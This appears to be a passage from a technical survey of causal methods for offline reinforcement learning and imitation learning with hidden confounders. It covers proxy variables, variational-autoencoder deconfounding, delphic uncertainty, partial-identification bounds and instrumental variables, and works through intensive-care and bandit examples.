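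Like the robust methods, P3O picks the worst case from a set, but its set reflects only the uncertainty from limited data. The uncertainty about a well-covered policy's value therefore shrinks towards zero as data arrive, unlike the range from a sensitivity model. The set does not allow for invalid proxies, so the guarantee offers no protection if the proxies are invalid. The paper is purely theoretical and does not show how the algorithm would perform with estimates as unstable as those in the sepsis test.

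### Imitation from noisy measurements

These evaluation methods all need recorded rewards. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) adapts the proxy approach to demonstrations without rewards, in a method called CausIL. The expert's action depends on the current recorded state and on a hidden state from one step earlier, such as the grip of the road. A noisy measurement of the hidden state, such as wheel slip, serves as W, and the previous recorded state serves as Z.

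CausIL uses the same matrix formula, with the recorded state as the treatment and the expert's action as the outcome. The formula then gives the probability of each action if someone set the current state to s without changing the distribution of the hidden state. The imitator takes the most probable action. It needs the measurement only in training, so a miscalibrated sensor cannot affect its actions afterward.

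Whether this is the right behaviour to copy depends on what changes at deployment. Suppose the road is icy 30 per cent of the time overall, but 80 per cent of the time when a car is moving slowly, because drivers slow down on ice. At low speed, the expert brakes gently on ice and accelerates otherwise. Cloning from speed alone brakes gently, while CausIL accelerates. If slow cars are still on ice 80 per cent of the time at deployment, cloning matches the expert 80 per cent of the time and CausIL 20 per cent. If a new speed limit makes every car slow, CausIL matches the expert 70 per cent of the time and cloning 30 per cent. Matching the expert's most common action also does not measure reward. In the two-armed example, CausIL would still earn 0.5.

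Bo and Ghassami tested the method on real vital signs from intensive care, with simulated actions and with blood lactate as the hidden state. In their charts, CausIL had lower error than cloning and stayed stable when the test conditions changed. One test reversed the relation between the measurement and lactate, an extreme change that affects only a policy that reads the measurement. The other kept only test cases with lactate in the top tenth. The theory predicts stability when each value of the hidden state is about as common as before, so it does not explain the good result in the second test.

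### Which premises the record can check

Miao and colleagues point out that an analyst can check from the data whether the matrix has an inverse. With two binary proxies, this means checking whether they are correlated among cases with the same action. But *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (Ghassami, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) says that completeness is untestable. Both are correct, because the matrix shows how many categories of the confounder the proxies can detect but not whether there are others.

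In the two-armed example, the hidden bit is 0 whenever the expert plays arm 1, so proxies that respond only to the bit are uncorrelated within each arm. The matrix then has no inverse, and the check correctly fails. If both proxies instead respond to another hidden trait unrelated to the reward, they are correlated and the check passes, but the formula gives arm 1 a value of 1 when its true value is 0.5.

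The same example shows why solving the bridge equation in the data is not enough. Every recorded reward is 1, so the constant function h = 1 solves it. But no function of these proxies is a true bridge, because the proxies contain no information about the bit. Shi and colleagues call any function that solves the equation in the data a "learnable" bridge. Every true bridge is learnable, but a learnable bridge may not be a true one, and their formulas require at least one true bridge to exist.

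Recovering the value also requires that the expert take every relevant action with positive probability for each value of the confounder. This holds in the sepsis simulator because 10 per cent of the expert's actions are random, but it fails for an expert that always acts on what it sees.

Justifying the independence conditions mostly requires knowing how the data arose. Suppose the hospital took the blood sample shortly after treatment began, and treatment raises the share of good results by five percentage points. The estimated recovery rate then falls from 0.50 to 0.48 with the accurate test and to 0.25 with the poor one, and more data would not correct either figure.

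Some of these failures can be detected in the data. If the nurse had used three ratings and the confounder had only two levels, the points for the three groups of treated patients would have to lie on one line. A clear departure from the line would show that a proxy is invalid or that the confounder has more levels, but a good fit would not rule out either problem. Miao and colleagues use a similar idea to test whether an action has any effect when Z has too few categories to identify the size of the effect. If treatment has no effect, the relation between test results and recovery is the same for treated and untreated patients. *Automating the Selection of Proxy Variables of Unmeasured Confounders* (2024) addresses how to choose proxies, including in cases with several confounders and proxies that affect the outcome.

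### Bounds from imperfect proxies

Ghassami and colleagues derive bounds for a single choice between two actions that do not need completeness. With only an outcome-side proxy W and rewards that are never negative, the mean reward if everyone got action x lies between

R̃(x) P(x) / max over w of P(x | w) and R̃(x) P(x) / min over w of P(x | w)

where R̃(x) is the recorded mean reward. In the hospital example, doctors treated 65 per cent of patients with a good test and 35 per cent of those with a bad one. The lower bound is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.65 = 0.46. The upper bound is 0.86, so the no-assumption bound of 0.80 applies instead.

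The bounds assume that an outcome bridge exists and is never negative. The accurate test satisfies this assumption, but the poor test does not, because its bridge takes the value −4.5. Doctors treated 51 per cent of patients with a good result on the poor test and 49 per cent of the others, so the formula gives a narrow range, 0.59 to 0.61, that excludes the true value of 0.50. A proxy that hardly responds to the confounder is almost unrelated to the action, and an analyst would see the same thing if there were no confounding. The assumption therefore has to rule out weak proxies, and an analyst with only one proxy in the record cannot confirm that it holds.

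Ghassami and colleagues give corresponding bounds for an action-side proxy. They also give bounds for two proxies that violate the usual assumptions, for instance because Z affects the outcome directly. These bounds also require non-negative bridge functions. With several valid proxies, the analyst can take the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound.

The table compares the results under different assumptions for the hospital with the accurate test, where the true rate is 0.50 and the true Γ is 3.

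| Assumption | Recovery rate if everyone got the treatment |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| Γ = 3 | 0.40 to 0.73 |
| One outcome-side proxy, bridge never negative | 0.46 to 0.80 |
| The same, with the bridge also never above 1 | 0.46 to 0.69 |
| Two valid proxies | 0.50 |

The fourth row comes from applying the same lower bound to failures. An analyst with two good proxies gets a much more useful answer than any cap gives, but has to defend several conditions that are either true or false. A cap is a single assumption that the analyst can vary until the conclusion changes. When both are available, the cap is a useful check on the proxies. If the proximal estimate falls outside the range for a generous Γ, either one of the assumptions is wrong or the estimate is unstable.

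For sequences, memoryless bounds and proxy methods suit different confounders. A lasting confounder, such as a patient's frailty, can invalidate the bounds, but it also affects earlier observations, which makes them better proxies. A memoryless confounder is independent of the past, so the previous observation is useless as a proxy. The analyst then needs a second measurement from the same step or has to assume a cap on the confounder's influence.

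## Learning the hidden confounder from data

The proxy formulas require someone to decide which recorded variables can serve as proxies, and of which kind. A more ambitious approach leaves most of this work to a neural network. The analyst assumes that some hidden variable u influences the action, the outcome and the other recorded variables, fits a model of all of them to the record, and then adjusts for u as if somebody had measured it:

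P(y | do(x)) = Σᵤ P(u) P(y | u, x)

In the hospital example, a model that found the mildly and severely ill groups would give the correct value, 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.50, instead of the recorded 0.60. But the record doesn't contain u, so both factors in the formula come from the fitted model.

### The causal effect variational autoencoder

Most of this work builds on the causal effect variational autoencoder (CEVAE) from *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models* (Louizos, Shalit and colleagues, 2017). In a variational autoencoder, an encoder turns each recorded case into a probability distribution over a few hidden numbers, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the case from a random draw from that distribution. CEVAE's decoder follows a causal diagram. One network predicts the proxies from u, another predicts the action from u, and a third predicts the outcome from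 u and the action.

Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the encoder when its output distribution differs from a standard normal. The ELBO is never higher than the log-probability of the data under the model, so a high ELBO means the model fits the data well.

The exact proxy formulas assume a known number of categories or a linear model. Louizos and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether a confounder such as socio-economic status is a category, a number or several numbers, and that a neural network can be used without specifying which. Unlike the exact formulas, their method comes without a proof that its answer is right. They prove that an analyst who recovers the joint distribution of u and the recorded variables also recovers the effect of the action. But they assume that the distribution can be recovered, and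 acknowledge that little theory shows when a variational autoencoder can do it.

Louizos and colleagues tested CEVAE on records of 11,984 pairs of American twins weighing under 2 kg at birth. The "treatment" was being the heavier twin. First-year mortality was 16.4 per cent for heavier twins and 18.9 per cent for lighter ones, so the true effect was −2.5 percentage points. To create confounding, they hid one twin from each pair in a way that depended on the length of the pregnancy, then replaced pregnancy length with three noisy copies. As they added noise, the error of the standard methods grew much more than CEVAE's, although CEVAE did slightly worse when there was little noise. CEVAE's error stayed low even when the copies were pure noise, so something else must have helped. Louizos and colleagues note that other recorded variables, such as a risk factor for early birth, may also have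 been proxies.

### Deconfounding reinforcement learning

Lu, Schölkopf and Hernández-Lobato (2018), in *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings*, extended this model to sequences of decisions. Their method has four steps:

1. Assume that each recorded episode has a hidden state sₜ, which changes from step to step, and a confounder u, which stays fixed.
2. Fit neural networks that predict the observation and the action from sₜ and u, the reward from sₜ, u and the action, and the next state from sₜ and the action. An encoder reads the whole episode, forwards and backwards, to infer u and the states.
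3. Calculate the reward for each state and action by averaging over u, so that P(y | s, do(x)) = Σᵤ P(u) P(y | s, x, u).
4. Use the fitted model as a simulator, and train a policy in it with an actor-critic algorithm, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value.

Step 3 removes the confounding, whereas an ordinary learner would give more weight to the values of u that usually accompany an action in the record. The method doesn't average over the state, because the new policy can respond to it.

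The main test used a simulated pendulum, with 140,000 training episodes of five noisy images each. A hidden binary variable affected both the reward and whether the recorded pushes were strong or weak. Strong pushes were better, but the two ordinary actor-critic learners chose weak ones more than half the time. The deconfounded learner chose strong pushes much more often and earned far more reward. In two related tests, the inferred values of the confounder u formed two clear clusters, even though the model assumed that u was normally distributed.

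These tests were favourable to the method because the confounder had two values and stayed fixed, and the recorded policy depended only on the confounder, not on the state. The theoretical argument is also weaker than it looks. Lu and colleagues write that Louizos and colleagues proved that the joint distribution can be recovered from the recorded variables, but the theorem assumes this. Elsewhere, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a variational autoencoder may not find the true model, and they rely on the experiments to show that the method is useful.

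### Using several actions to infer the confounder

Another method, the deconfounder, is used to infer u from the actions themselves. Wang and Blei proposed it in 2018, and their *Multiple Causes* (2019) illustrates it with diet and body fat. A person's lifestyle, which is not recorded, affects both which foods they eat and their body fat. The foods that people tend to eat together give some information about lifestyle, so the analyst fits a model in which a hidden variable explains these patterns, then adjusts for that variable. The analyst can check how well the model explains the foods, but this does not test the estimated effects.

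In a sequence of decisions, the expert's successive actions can serve the same purpose as the foods. Bica, Alaa and van der Schaar applied the idea to patients who receive several treatments over time, and Hatt and Feuerriegel applied it to sequences with only one treatment per step. Both methods infer a substitute for the confounder from the patient's history and use it as an input to a model that predicts outcomes.

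*On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) proves that the actions and outcomes alone are not enough, even if the actions reveal the hidden variable's exact distribution. The following example applies the argument to a sequence.

Suppose again that the expert responds to a fixed, fair hidden bit, choosing action 1 with probability 2/3 if the bit is 1 and 1/3 if it is 0, and that each episode ends in success or failure. With three or more decisions per episode, the pattern of actions is enough to work out these probabilities. If 60 per cent of the episodes in which the expert always took action 1 succeeded, how often would a policy of always taking action 1 succeed?

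Let a be that policy's success rate when the bit is 1, and b its success rate when the bit is 0. The answer is (a + b)/2. With three decisions, the bit is 1 in eight ninths of the episodes where the expert always took action 1, so the record shows only that

(8/9) a + (1/9) b = 0.6

Models with different a and b can satisfy this equation and fit the data equally well, but give the policy different values. The policy's value is 0.60 when a = b = 0.6, 0.34 when a = 0.675 and b = 0, and 0.78 when a = 0.55 and b = 1.

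Longer episodes reveal the bit more clearly but make the range wider, if the recorded success rate is still 60 per cent:

| Decisions per episode | Share of always-1 episodes where the bit is 1 | Possible success rate of always taking action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 0.34 to 0.78 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 0.30 to 0.80 |

The last row matches the no-assumption range in the 60 per cent example. The actions reveal the bit only because the expert acts differently depending on its value. The better they reveal it, the fewer episodes show what happens if someone always takes action 1 when the bit is 0.

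By D'Amour's theorem, the effect is identified in this setting only if there is no confounding or the analyst restricts the form of the outcome model. Such a restriction may not be enough. In a second example, all the relationships are linear, but the data can't distinguish the true effects from effects with the opposite sign or effects nearly twice as large. Adding more actions doesn't solve this.

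D'Amour also fitted such a model to 15,000 simulated cases with six actions. A weak penalty term, of the kind analysts routinely add to stabilise a fit, could push the estimate to any point in the possible range. When the data also included two proxies, the penalty had little effect, but the estimates still varied considerably between samples.

### When the data include proxies

CEVAE uses proxies, so D'Amour's theorem does not rule it out. *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation* (Rissanen and Marttinen, 2021) therefore tests whether CEVAE's estimates approach the correct answer as the amount of data grows, including on problems that an exact proxy formula can solve.

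| Data | Result with CEVAE |
|---|---|
| Linear relationships, bell-curve variables | Approached the correct effect |
| All variables binary | Settled near the correct effect but not on it |
| Linear, with near-copies of the proxies added | Treated the proxies as if they were the confounder |
| Infant-health records with a simulated treatment and outcome | Same failure as with the near-copies |
| Images as proxies | Did not settle on any answer |

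The binary case failed because the model assumed a bell curve for a confounder with two values. A version with a binary hidden variable could find the correct effect, but on some datasets training got stuck at a worse solution.

The near-copies caused a different problem. The ELBO rewards the model for reconstructing every recorded variable, so duplicating the proxies doubles their weight. The model then uses its hidden variable to store the proxies instead of representing the confounder. Halving the weight on the proxies fixed this. With the images, a weight of 0.05 gave almost exactly the right answer, while 0.1 and 0.01 did not. With the infant-health data, no weight worked consistently. An analyst who doesn't already know the true effect has no clear way to choose the weight.

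Rissanen and Marttinen also found two fitted models with practically the same ELBO but different effects, only one of them correct. Both models had two hidden dimensions when one would have been enough. Training from random starting points rarely led to the wrong solution because variational autoencoders tend to stop using unneeded dimensions, though this tendency is usually a nuisance. CEVAE did not converge to the correct effect on the twins data that Louizos and colleagues had introduced.

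Louizos and colleagues defend flexible latent-variable methods by arguing that the form of a real confounder is unknown, and that an exact formula based on the wrong form has no guarantee either. Lu and colleagues add that every observation in an episode is another proxy for a fixed confounder, and that earlier theory shows similar models are identifiable if the hidden variables are categorical. *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (2021) agrees that CEVAE cannot reliably recover the confounder even from simple data, and proposes a different model that does not need to recover it.

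Wang and Blei reply that some causes can serve as proxies for others. This is correct, but the usual proxy conditions then require at least one cause with no effect of its own on the outcome, such as a food that doesn't affect body fat, and the analyst has to know which one it is. D'Amour's later *Comment* (2019) still doesn't accept the deconfounder as a way to estimate a single value, but suggests that the method's description of confounding could be useful for sensitivity analysis.

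These replies support latent-variable models only under particular conditions. A good fit to the recorded data is not evidence that those conditions hold, because D'Amour's competing models fit equally well.

### A confounder that stays fixed

A confounder that never changes during an episode, such as an unrecorded genetic condition, can leave traces in both the expert's actions and the environment's responses. Kausik and colleagues call this a global confounder. They show that when the confounder is global, an analyst can estimate a policy's value consistently, meaning that the error disappears as the data grow.

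Suppose half of patients have a hidden trait that makes a treatment work better. Treatment stabilises unstable patients 80 per cent of the time if they have the trait and 40 per cent of the time if they don't. Guessing whether a patient has the trait from the result of one such treated step would be right only 70 per cent of the time. Counting the successes over five such steps gives the right answer for about 83 per cent of patients, and over twenty for about 97 per cent.

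Kausik and colleagues use an existing method for clustering episodes that come from a mixture of Markov decision processes. If the clusters are correct, everyone in a cluster has the same value of the confounder, so there is no hidden confounding within it. The analyst can evaluate the new policy separately in each cluster with ordinary methods, then average the results according to how common the clusters are. The clusters don't need names, because a policy that can't see the confounder acts the same way in all of them. (Tennenholtz and colleagues' imitator, which has to act differently in each context, does need them.)

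This reasoning needs several conditions:

- The confounder has a limited number of values and stays fixed throughout the episode.
- The environment responds differently for different values, in states that the episodes actually visit.
- The episodes are long enough to reveal the difference.
- Within each cluster, the expert sometimes takes every action that the new policy would take.
- Each value of the confounder is as common at deployment as in the data.

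The earlier example shows why it helps if the environment reveals the confounder. With five decisions per episode, the bit is 0 in one of every 33 episodes where the expert always took action 1. If the patient's responses reveal the bit, the analyst can find these bit-0 episodes and count how many succeeded. The value of always taking action 1 is then identified, but estimating it takes a lot of data, since 10,000 episodes would include only about 21 of these bit-0 episodes.

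Kausik and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on recorded states and actions, so their method, like robust fitted-Q iteration, also works on demonstrations without recorded rewards. In a sepsis simulator, it clearly outperformed fitted-Q evaluation and a policy-learning method, both of which ignored the confounder. The method would not help with a memoryless confounder.

### Delphic uncertainty

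If no such structure is available, an analyst can treat disagreement between fitted models as a warning, as Pace and colleagues do with delphic uncertainty. Each model should be a compatible world, meaning that it fully describes the hidden variable, the expert's policy and the environment, and reproduces the recorded data.

Suppose an analyst fits two worlds to the hospital record, each on two random resamples of the data. The first world assumes no confounding and estimates that 58 and 62 per cent of patients would recover if everyone were treated. The second includes hidden severity and estimates 48 and 52 per cent. There are three sources of uncertainty about whether a patient recovers:

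| Source | Variance in the example | With unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance differences between patients (aleatoric) | 0.2446 | Stays |
| Disagreement between resamples within a world (epistemic) | 0.0004 | Disappears |
| Disagreement between the worlds' averages, 0.60 and 0.50 (delphic) | 0.0025 | Stays |

Pace and colleagues prove that the total variance is always the sum of these three parts. Chance makes the largest contribution here, but it averages out over many patients and, unlike the delphic part, doesn't affect which policy is better on average.

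The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train several variational autoencoders on the record. Each one infers a hidden context from an episode, then predicts the expert's actions and future reward from the state and context. The models differ in the number of hidden dimensions and in how widely the hidden values are assumed to vary.
2. For each state and action, calculate the value of the current policy in every world by reweighting the predictions.
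3. Take the variance of these values across worlds as the delphic uncertainty.
4. Train a policy with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a standard method that already discourages actions the data rarely contain. Subtract λ times the delphic uncertainty from the target value at each update, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

### Tests in intensive care

The first test used a sepsis simulator whose data omitted whether patients had diabetes. The estimated delphic uncertainty increased as confounding got stronger and did not shrink with more data. It was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effect depended on diabetes in the simulator. This is good evidence that the measure responds to confounding and not just to unfamiliar states.

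Pace and colleagues define Γ as the largest ratio between the probabilities of an action in two contexts, so their values cannot be compared with caps on the odds. At Γ = 46, the delphic method scored 54.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 38.5 for behaviour cloning and 31.1 for CQL. A learner that could practise in the simulator scored 67.8. With a different form of penalty, which excluded actions with high delphic uncertainty, the delphic method scored 24.6, lower than CQL without any correction.

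The second test used records of more than 33,000 stays in a Swiss intensive-care unit. The policy had to decide when to give fluids and vasopressors. Pace and colleagues added confounding by removing up to 14 variables from the training data, then used those variables to estimate how well each policy would perform. The table shows some of the scores, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of ±0.5 to ±1.7 points.

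| Variables removed | Γ | Behaviour cloning | CQL | Delphic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| All 14 | About 200 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

The penalty helped when the missing variables strongly influenced the doctors' decisions and did little harm otherwise. The gains were much smaller than in the simulator. The scores are only estimates, and they correct for the variables that Pace and colleagues removed but not for anything the hospital never recorded.

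Six clinicians also compared treatment recommendations for 45 synthetic patients without knowing which method had produced them. They tended to prefer the delphic policy to behaviour cloning when much of the patient's background was hidden, and behaviour cloning when most of it was visible. One said they would probably treat more conservatively if they lacked information about a patient. The delphic policy was also more conservative for many severely ill patients, recommending less fluid and fewer vasopressors than the doctors had given them.

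### Can a finite ensemble provide a guarantee?

The method can guarantee a minimum value only if the trained models include the worst compatible world, or one nearly as bad. Pace and colleagues used 10 worlds for the simulator and 15 for the hospital data, because adding more hardly changed the average uncertainty. This shows that more models of the same kind would make little difference, but not that the models cover the compatible set. Pace and colleagues describe how best to approximate that set as an open question.

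The models may well miss the worst world, because each is trained to fit the record and the worst world fits no better than a harmless one. In D'Amour's experiment, a weak penalty determined which of the equally good models the fit selected. Models with similar penalties might therefore agree because of the penalties rather than the environment. Variational autoencoders also tend to ignore unneeded dimensions, which helped Rissanen and Marttinen's estimates but could be harmful here. If all the models ignored their hidden variables, they would reproduce the estimate that assumes no confounding, and the delphic uncertainty would be close to zero however strong the confounding was.

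Including the worst world in the ensemble would not be enough, because the penalty depends on the variance rather than the lowest value. Suppose nine worlds give an action a value of 0.60 and one gives it 0.30. The variance is 0.0081, so with λ = 1, the largest value that Pace and colleagues tried, a single penalty lowers the estimate by less than 0.01. Taking the minimum across the worlds would give 0.30, but the result would then depend heavily on a single model, which might be badly trained.

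Pace and colleagues argue that λ and the number of worlds need less expert judgement than the Γ of a sensitivity model. They chose λ by evaluating the learned policies on held-out data. If that evaluation doesn't account for the confounder either, it may favour a penalty that is too small. Γ is also easier to challenge than λ, because it caps the odds in a way that describes the expert's behaviour, while λ has no meaning outside the algorithm. For a single decision, Hess and colleagues derived a closed form that covers every environment the cap allows, without searching through a sample of models. No comparable formula exists for a lasting confounder in a long episode with many recorded variables, the situation Pace and colleagues designed their method for. There, delphic uncertainty can identify decisions that are sensitive to confounding, but a low value does not show that a decision is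 safe.

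## Information beyond the demonstrations that restores a guarantee

Demonstrations can leave the effects of actions uncertain, and the expert may have used information that the imitator will never have. Extra data can solve the first problem but not always the second. In the two-armed example, the imitator could not match the expert even with unlimited trials of both arms. Some of the guarantees below therefore concern only the best policy the learner can carry out, not the expert's performance.

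### Rewards from the learner's own actions

The impossibility results of Tennenholtz and colleagues assume that the imitator never sees a reward. In the example with matching and opposing experts, seeing the reward from a single trial would be enough to tell which expert was right. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore also study a learner that acts in the real environment, where it sees both the context and the reward, and can also use the demonstrations.

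A simple way to use the demonstrations is to maximise reward minus a penalty for visiting states and taking actions at different rates from the expert. This penalty can cause mistakes if the mix of contexts has changed. Suppose the right action always matches the context, and context 0 occurs in 70 per cent of the demonstrations but 30 per cent of cases at deployment. The expert takes action 0 in 70 per cent of the demonstrations. A learner that kept to this frequency at deployment could be right at most 60 per cent of the time, because it would have to take action 0 in more than half of the context-1 cases.

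Corrective trajectory sampling gives some demonstrations more weight than others. Each demonstration took place in one context from start to finish, so reweighting whole demonstrations changes the mix of contexts, even though nobody knows which context each one came from. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect its states and actions.
2. Draw several random sets of weights for the demonstrations, and keep the set that brings them closest to the policy's behaviour.
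3. Train a network to measure the remaining difference between the two.
4. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, using the real reward minus a multiple of the network's output.

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that a version of this algorithm gets within ε of the best policy after a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving the error can take sixteen times as many samples. The result holds whatever the shift, as long as every context at deployment also occurs in the demonstrations.

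However, a learner that sees the context and the reward could find the best policy without any demonstrations. The theorem shows that confounded demonstrations do no lasting harm, but Tennenholtz and colleagues leave open whether they speed up learning. They would not in the example above, because the weights can produce any share of action 0. The penalty therefore disappears for every policy, and the learner can learn only from the reward. Demonstrations of longer tasks provide more information, because no set of weights can produce a movement that the expert never made.

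The experiments are more encouraging. In four simulated tasks, a robot helped disabled patients to eat, drink, dress or bathe. The demonstrations omitted the patient's build, impairment and preferences. Even without the correction, learners with demonstrations learned better policies than a learner without them in all four tasks. In feeding, drinking and dressing, success depended heavily on the size of the shift, and the correction could improve results considerably. The demonstrations had an advantage here because the expert had trained on a detailed reward, while the learner received only a sparse one. In the recommender simulation, where pure imitation had produced a catastrophic policy, a learner with rewards also benefited from the demonstrations under a strong shift.

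### Inferring the hidden variable while acting

In Ruan and colleagues' theorem, the hidden variable starts afresh at every step. If it instead stays fixed for an episode, an imitator may be able to infer it from how the environment responds. But cloning the expert with the history as input can teach the imitator the wrong way to infer it.

Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, illustrate the problem with five arms, one of which is special. The special arm succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which arm is special and pulls it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. In the demonstrations, a pull is therefore good evidence that the arm is special. The imitator's own pulls are not, because it doesn't know which arm is special. A cloned policy treats them as evidence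 anyway:

| After the imitator's first pull | Cloned policy | Correct inference |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that this arm is special, if the pull succeeded | 82% | 43% |
| Belief that this arm is special, if the pull failed | 33% | 8% |
| Chance of repeating the arm after a success | 51% | 31% |
| Chance of repeating the arm after a failure | 27% | 14% |

The belief was 20 per cent before the pull, so even a failure raises that belief under the cloned policy. The imitator tends to keep pulling whichever arm it tried first. Similarly, a self-driving car could take its own speed as evidence that the road is not icy, because the human drivers it imitates slowed down when they knew about ice.

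With u for the hidden variable, the cloned policy's belief is proportional to

P(u) · product over past steps of T(s, x, s′ | u) · P(x | s, u)

The correct belief leaves out the last factor, the expert's propensity, and keeps only the evidence from the environment's responses. Averaging the expert's behaviour over this belief gives the interventional policy. The two policies differ most when the expert acts predictably and the environment is noisy.

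A learner can obtain the interventional policy from three kinds of data. With access to the expert, it can use DAgger (2011), in which the learner acts and the expert then says what it would have done in each situation. The actions in the history are the learner's own, so the learner cannot mistake them for evidence about u.

The method of Vuorio and colleagues needs no such queries, but the imitator must be able to practise in the environment. An encoder learns to infer u from the practice episodes by predicting the next state. Since the imitator chose its actions without seeing u, the encoder can learn about u only from the environment's responses. The method then runs the encoder on the expert's episodes and trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the state and the inferred u. At deployment, the agent alternates between updating its inference and acting on it.

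The last option uses only demonstrations. Vuorio and colleagues prove that infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length identify the interventional policy if each one visits every combination of state and action infinitely often. The five-arm expert meets this condition because it keeps pulling each arm some of the time. If it always pulled the special arm, no demonstration would show how often the other four succeed. The learner counts transitions and actions separately in each demonstration. When acting, it averages the expert's behaviour across demonstrations, giving more weight to those whose transitions fit what it has seen so far.

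Under all of these options, the imitator still does worse at first because it starts without the expert's knowledge. On the first pull, the interventional policy picks the special arm 20 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the expert. It approaches the expert's behaviour as it gathers evidence, but it does not deliberately explore to get there faster. If u affects only a reward that the imitator never sees, it gathers no evidence about u.

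Vuorio and colleagues also tested their method on a lunar lander whose engine controls might be swapped, a running robot with a hidden target speed, and a four-legged robot with a hidden goal. The method clearly outperformed cloning with a memory of the history, matching DAgger in two tasks and coming close in the third. GAIL beat cloning only on the lander. The tests used unlimited demonstrations and environments with added noise, which makes cloning fail. The method also assumes that u never changes during an episode, but a car may drive on and off ice several times in one journey.

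### Starting online learning with offline bounds

If the record includes rewards, bounds calculated from it can reduce the number of experiments a learner needs to run. The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) tries the action with the highest optimistic score, which is the action's average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks with more trials. The usual measure of performance is regret, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action.

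Treating confounded records as if they were trials can be worse than ignoring them. Bareinboim and colleagues simulate the clinic that does not record age, with treatment 0 curing 40 per cent of patients and treatment 1 curing 30 per cent. Among 5,000 recorded patients, about 1,000 received treatment 0 and none of them recovered. If the learner pools these records with its own trials, it needs about 3,000 trials of treatment 0 just to bring that treatment's average up to 30 per cent. In the simulation, the bias did not fully disappear until the end of 10,000 trials.

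UCB⁺, which builds on earlier work by Zhang and Bareinboim, uses the record only through its no-assumption bounds. If an action's optimistic score falls outside its bounds, the algorithm moves the score to the nearer bound. Suppose treatment 1 cures only 10 per cent of patients and treatment 0 cures 40 per cent. The record then limits the cure rate to between 10 and 30 per cent for treatment 1 and between 0 and 80 per cent for treatment 0, so it cannot rank them. But UCB⁺ almost always scores treatment 0 above 40 per cent and never scores treatment 1 above 30, so the clinic hardly ever has to give treatment 1 to find out that it is worse.

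Valid bounds either help or make no difference. For 10,000 patients, the theorems limit the expected regret to about 247 recoveries with UCB and 1.3 with UCB⁺. These are only upper limits, but in the simulation UCB⁺ settled on the better treatment almost immediately. When treatment 1 cured 30 per cent of patients, its upper bound of 50 per cent was too high to rule it out, and the two algorithms performed almost identically.

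The sequential version bounds each transition and reward given the whole history, so it does not require the confounder to be memoryless. In a simulation with two treatment stages, the best policy had a value of 0.676 and the upper bound for one of the worse policies was 0.628, which gave UCB⁺ a large advantage. In another version of the simulation, that policy's upper bound was 0.988 and the advantage disappeared.

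Bruns-Smith and Zhou apply the idea to continuous states, using their sensitivity bounds for memoryless confounders. At each step, their algorithm uses the smaller of two upper limits on an action's value, one from its own trials and one from the confounded data. They simulated four-step episodes with four actions and a true Γ of 3. After 250 episodes, the algorithm had less than half the regret of one that started from scratch. An algorithm that treated the confounded data as its own trials had more than ten times the regret of the one that started from scratch.

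If Γ is set too low, bounds that depend on it can lead a learner to rule out the best action, a risk that no-assumption bounds do not carry. Suppose the expert took an action in half of cases and succeeded in 20 per cent of those. The action's overall success rate can be at most 30 per cent at Γ = 2, but could be 50 per cent at Γ = 4. If the true value is 4, the action does succeed 50 per cent of the time, and another action succeeds 45 per cent of the time, a learner that assumes Γ = 2 may never try the better action and so never collect data that could reveal the mistake.

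### Instruments from the history

Some hidden variables are noise that the expert cannot see either, such as wind that pushes a drone off course and also disturbs the pilot's recorded movements. In such cases, an instrument is a recorded variable that affects the current state but is independent of the noise in the current action.

Suppose the pilot always corrects half of the drone's deviation from its course. The current deviation is s = z + e, where z depends on the drone's position some time ago and e is the effect of recent wind. The same wind is still blowing, so the recorded movement is x = −0.5 s + e. If z and e are independent and have equal variance, regressing x on s gives a slope of −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, and a cloned policy never corrects. But when z is one metre larger, s is on average one metre larger and x is on average half a metre lower, so dividing the change in x by the change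 in s gives the pilot's rule, −0.5.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* turns this idea into an algorithm called DML-IL. It assumes that the noise adds to the expert's chosen action, has no direct effect on the reward, and is independent of the noise k steps earlier. The history up to k steps ago can then serve as the instrument. With hₜ for the history up to step t, the algorithm looks for a policy π that satisfies

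average of xₜ − π(hₜ), given hₜ₋ₖ, = 0

It first fits a model that generates the next k steps from the older history. It then trains the policy on these generated steps, because the recorded ones contain the same noise as the action.

The policy that this identifies is the expert's average action given the history, which may differ from what the expert would do in a particular case. The paper bounds the loss compared with the expert over T steps by

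T² (c ε ν + 2δ)

Here ε is the fitting error, ν measures how weak the instrument is, c depends on the noise, and δ measures how much of the expert's private information the history fails to reveal. More data can reduce ε but not δ. The paper's claim that its assumptions avoid Ruan and colleagues' impossibility result is true for identifying the history-dependent policy, but not for matching the expert. If the expert responds to new private information at every step, δ stays large, as in the two-armed example, where the average action amounts to tossing a coin.

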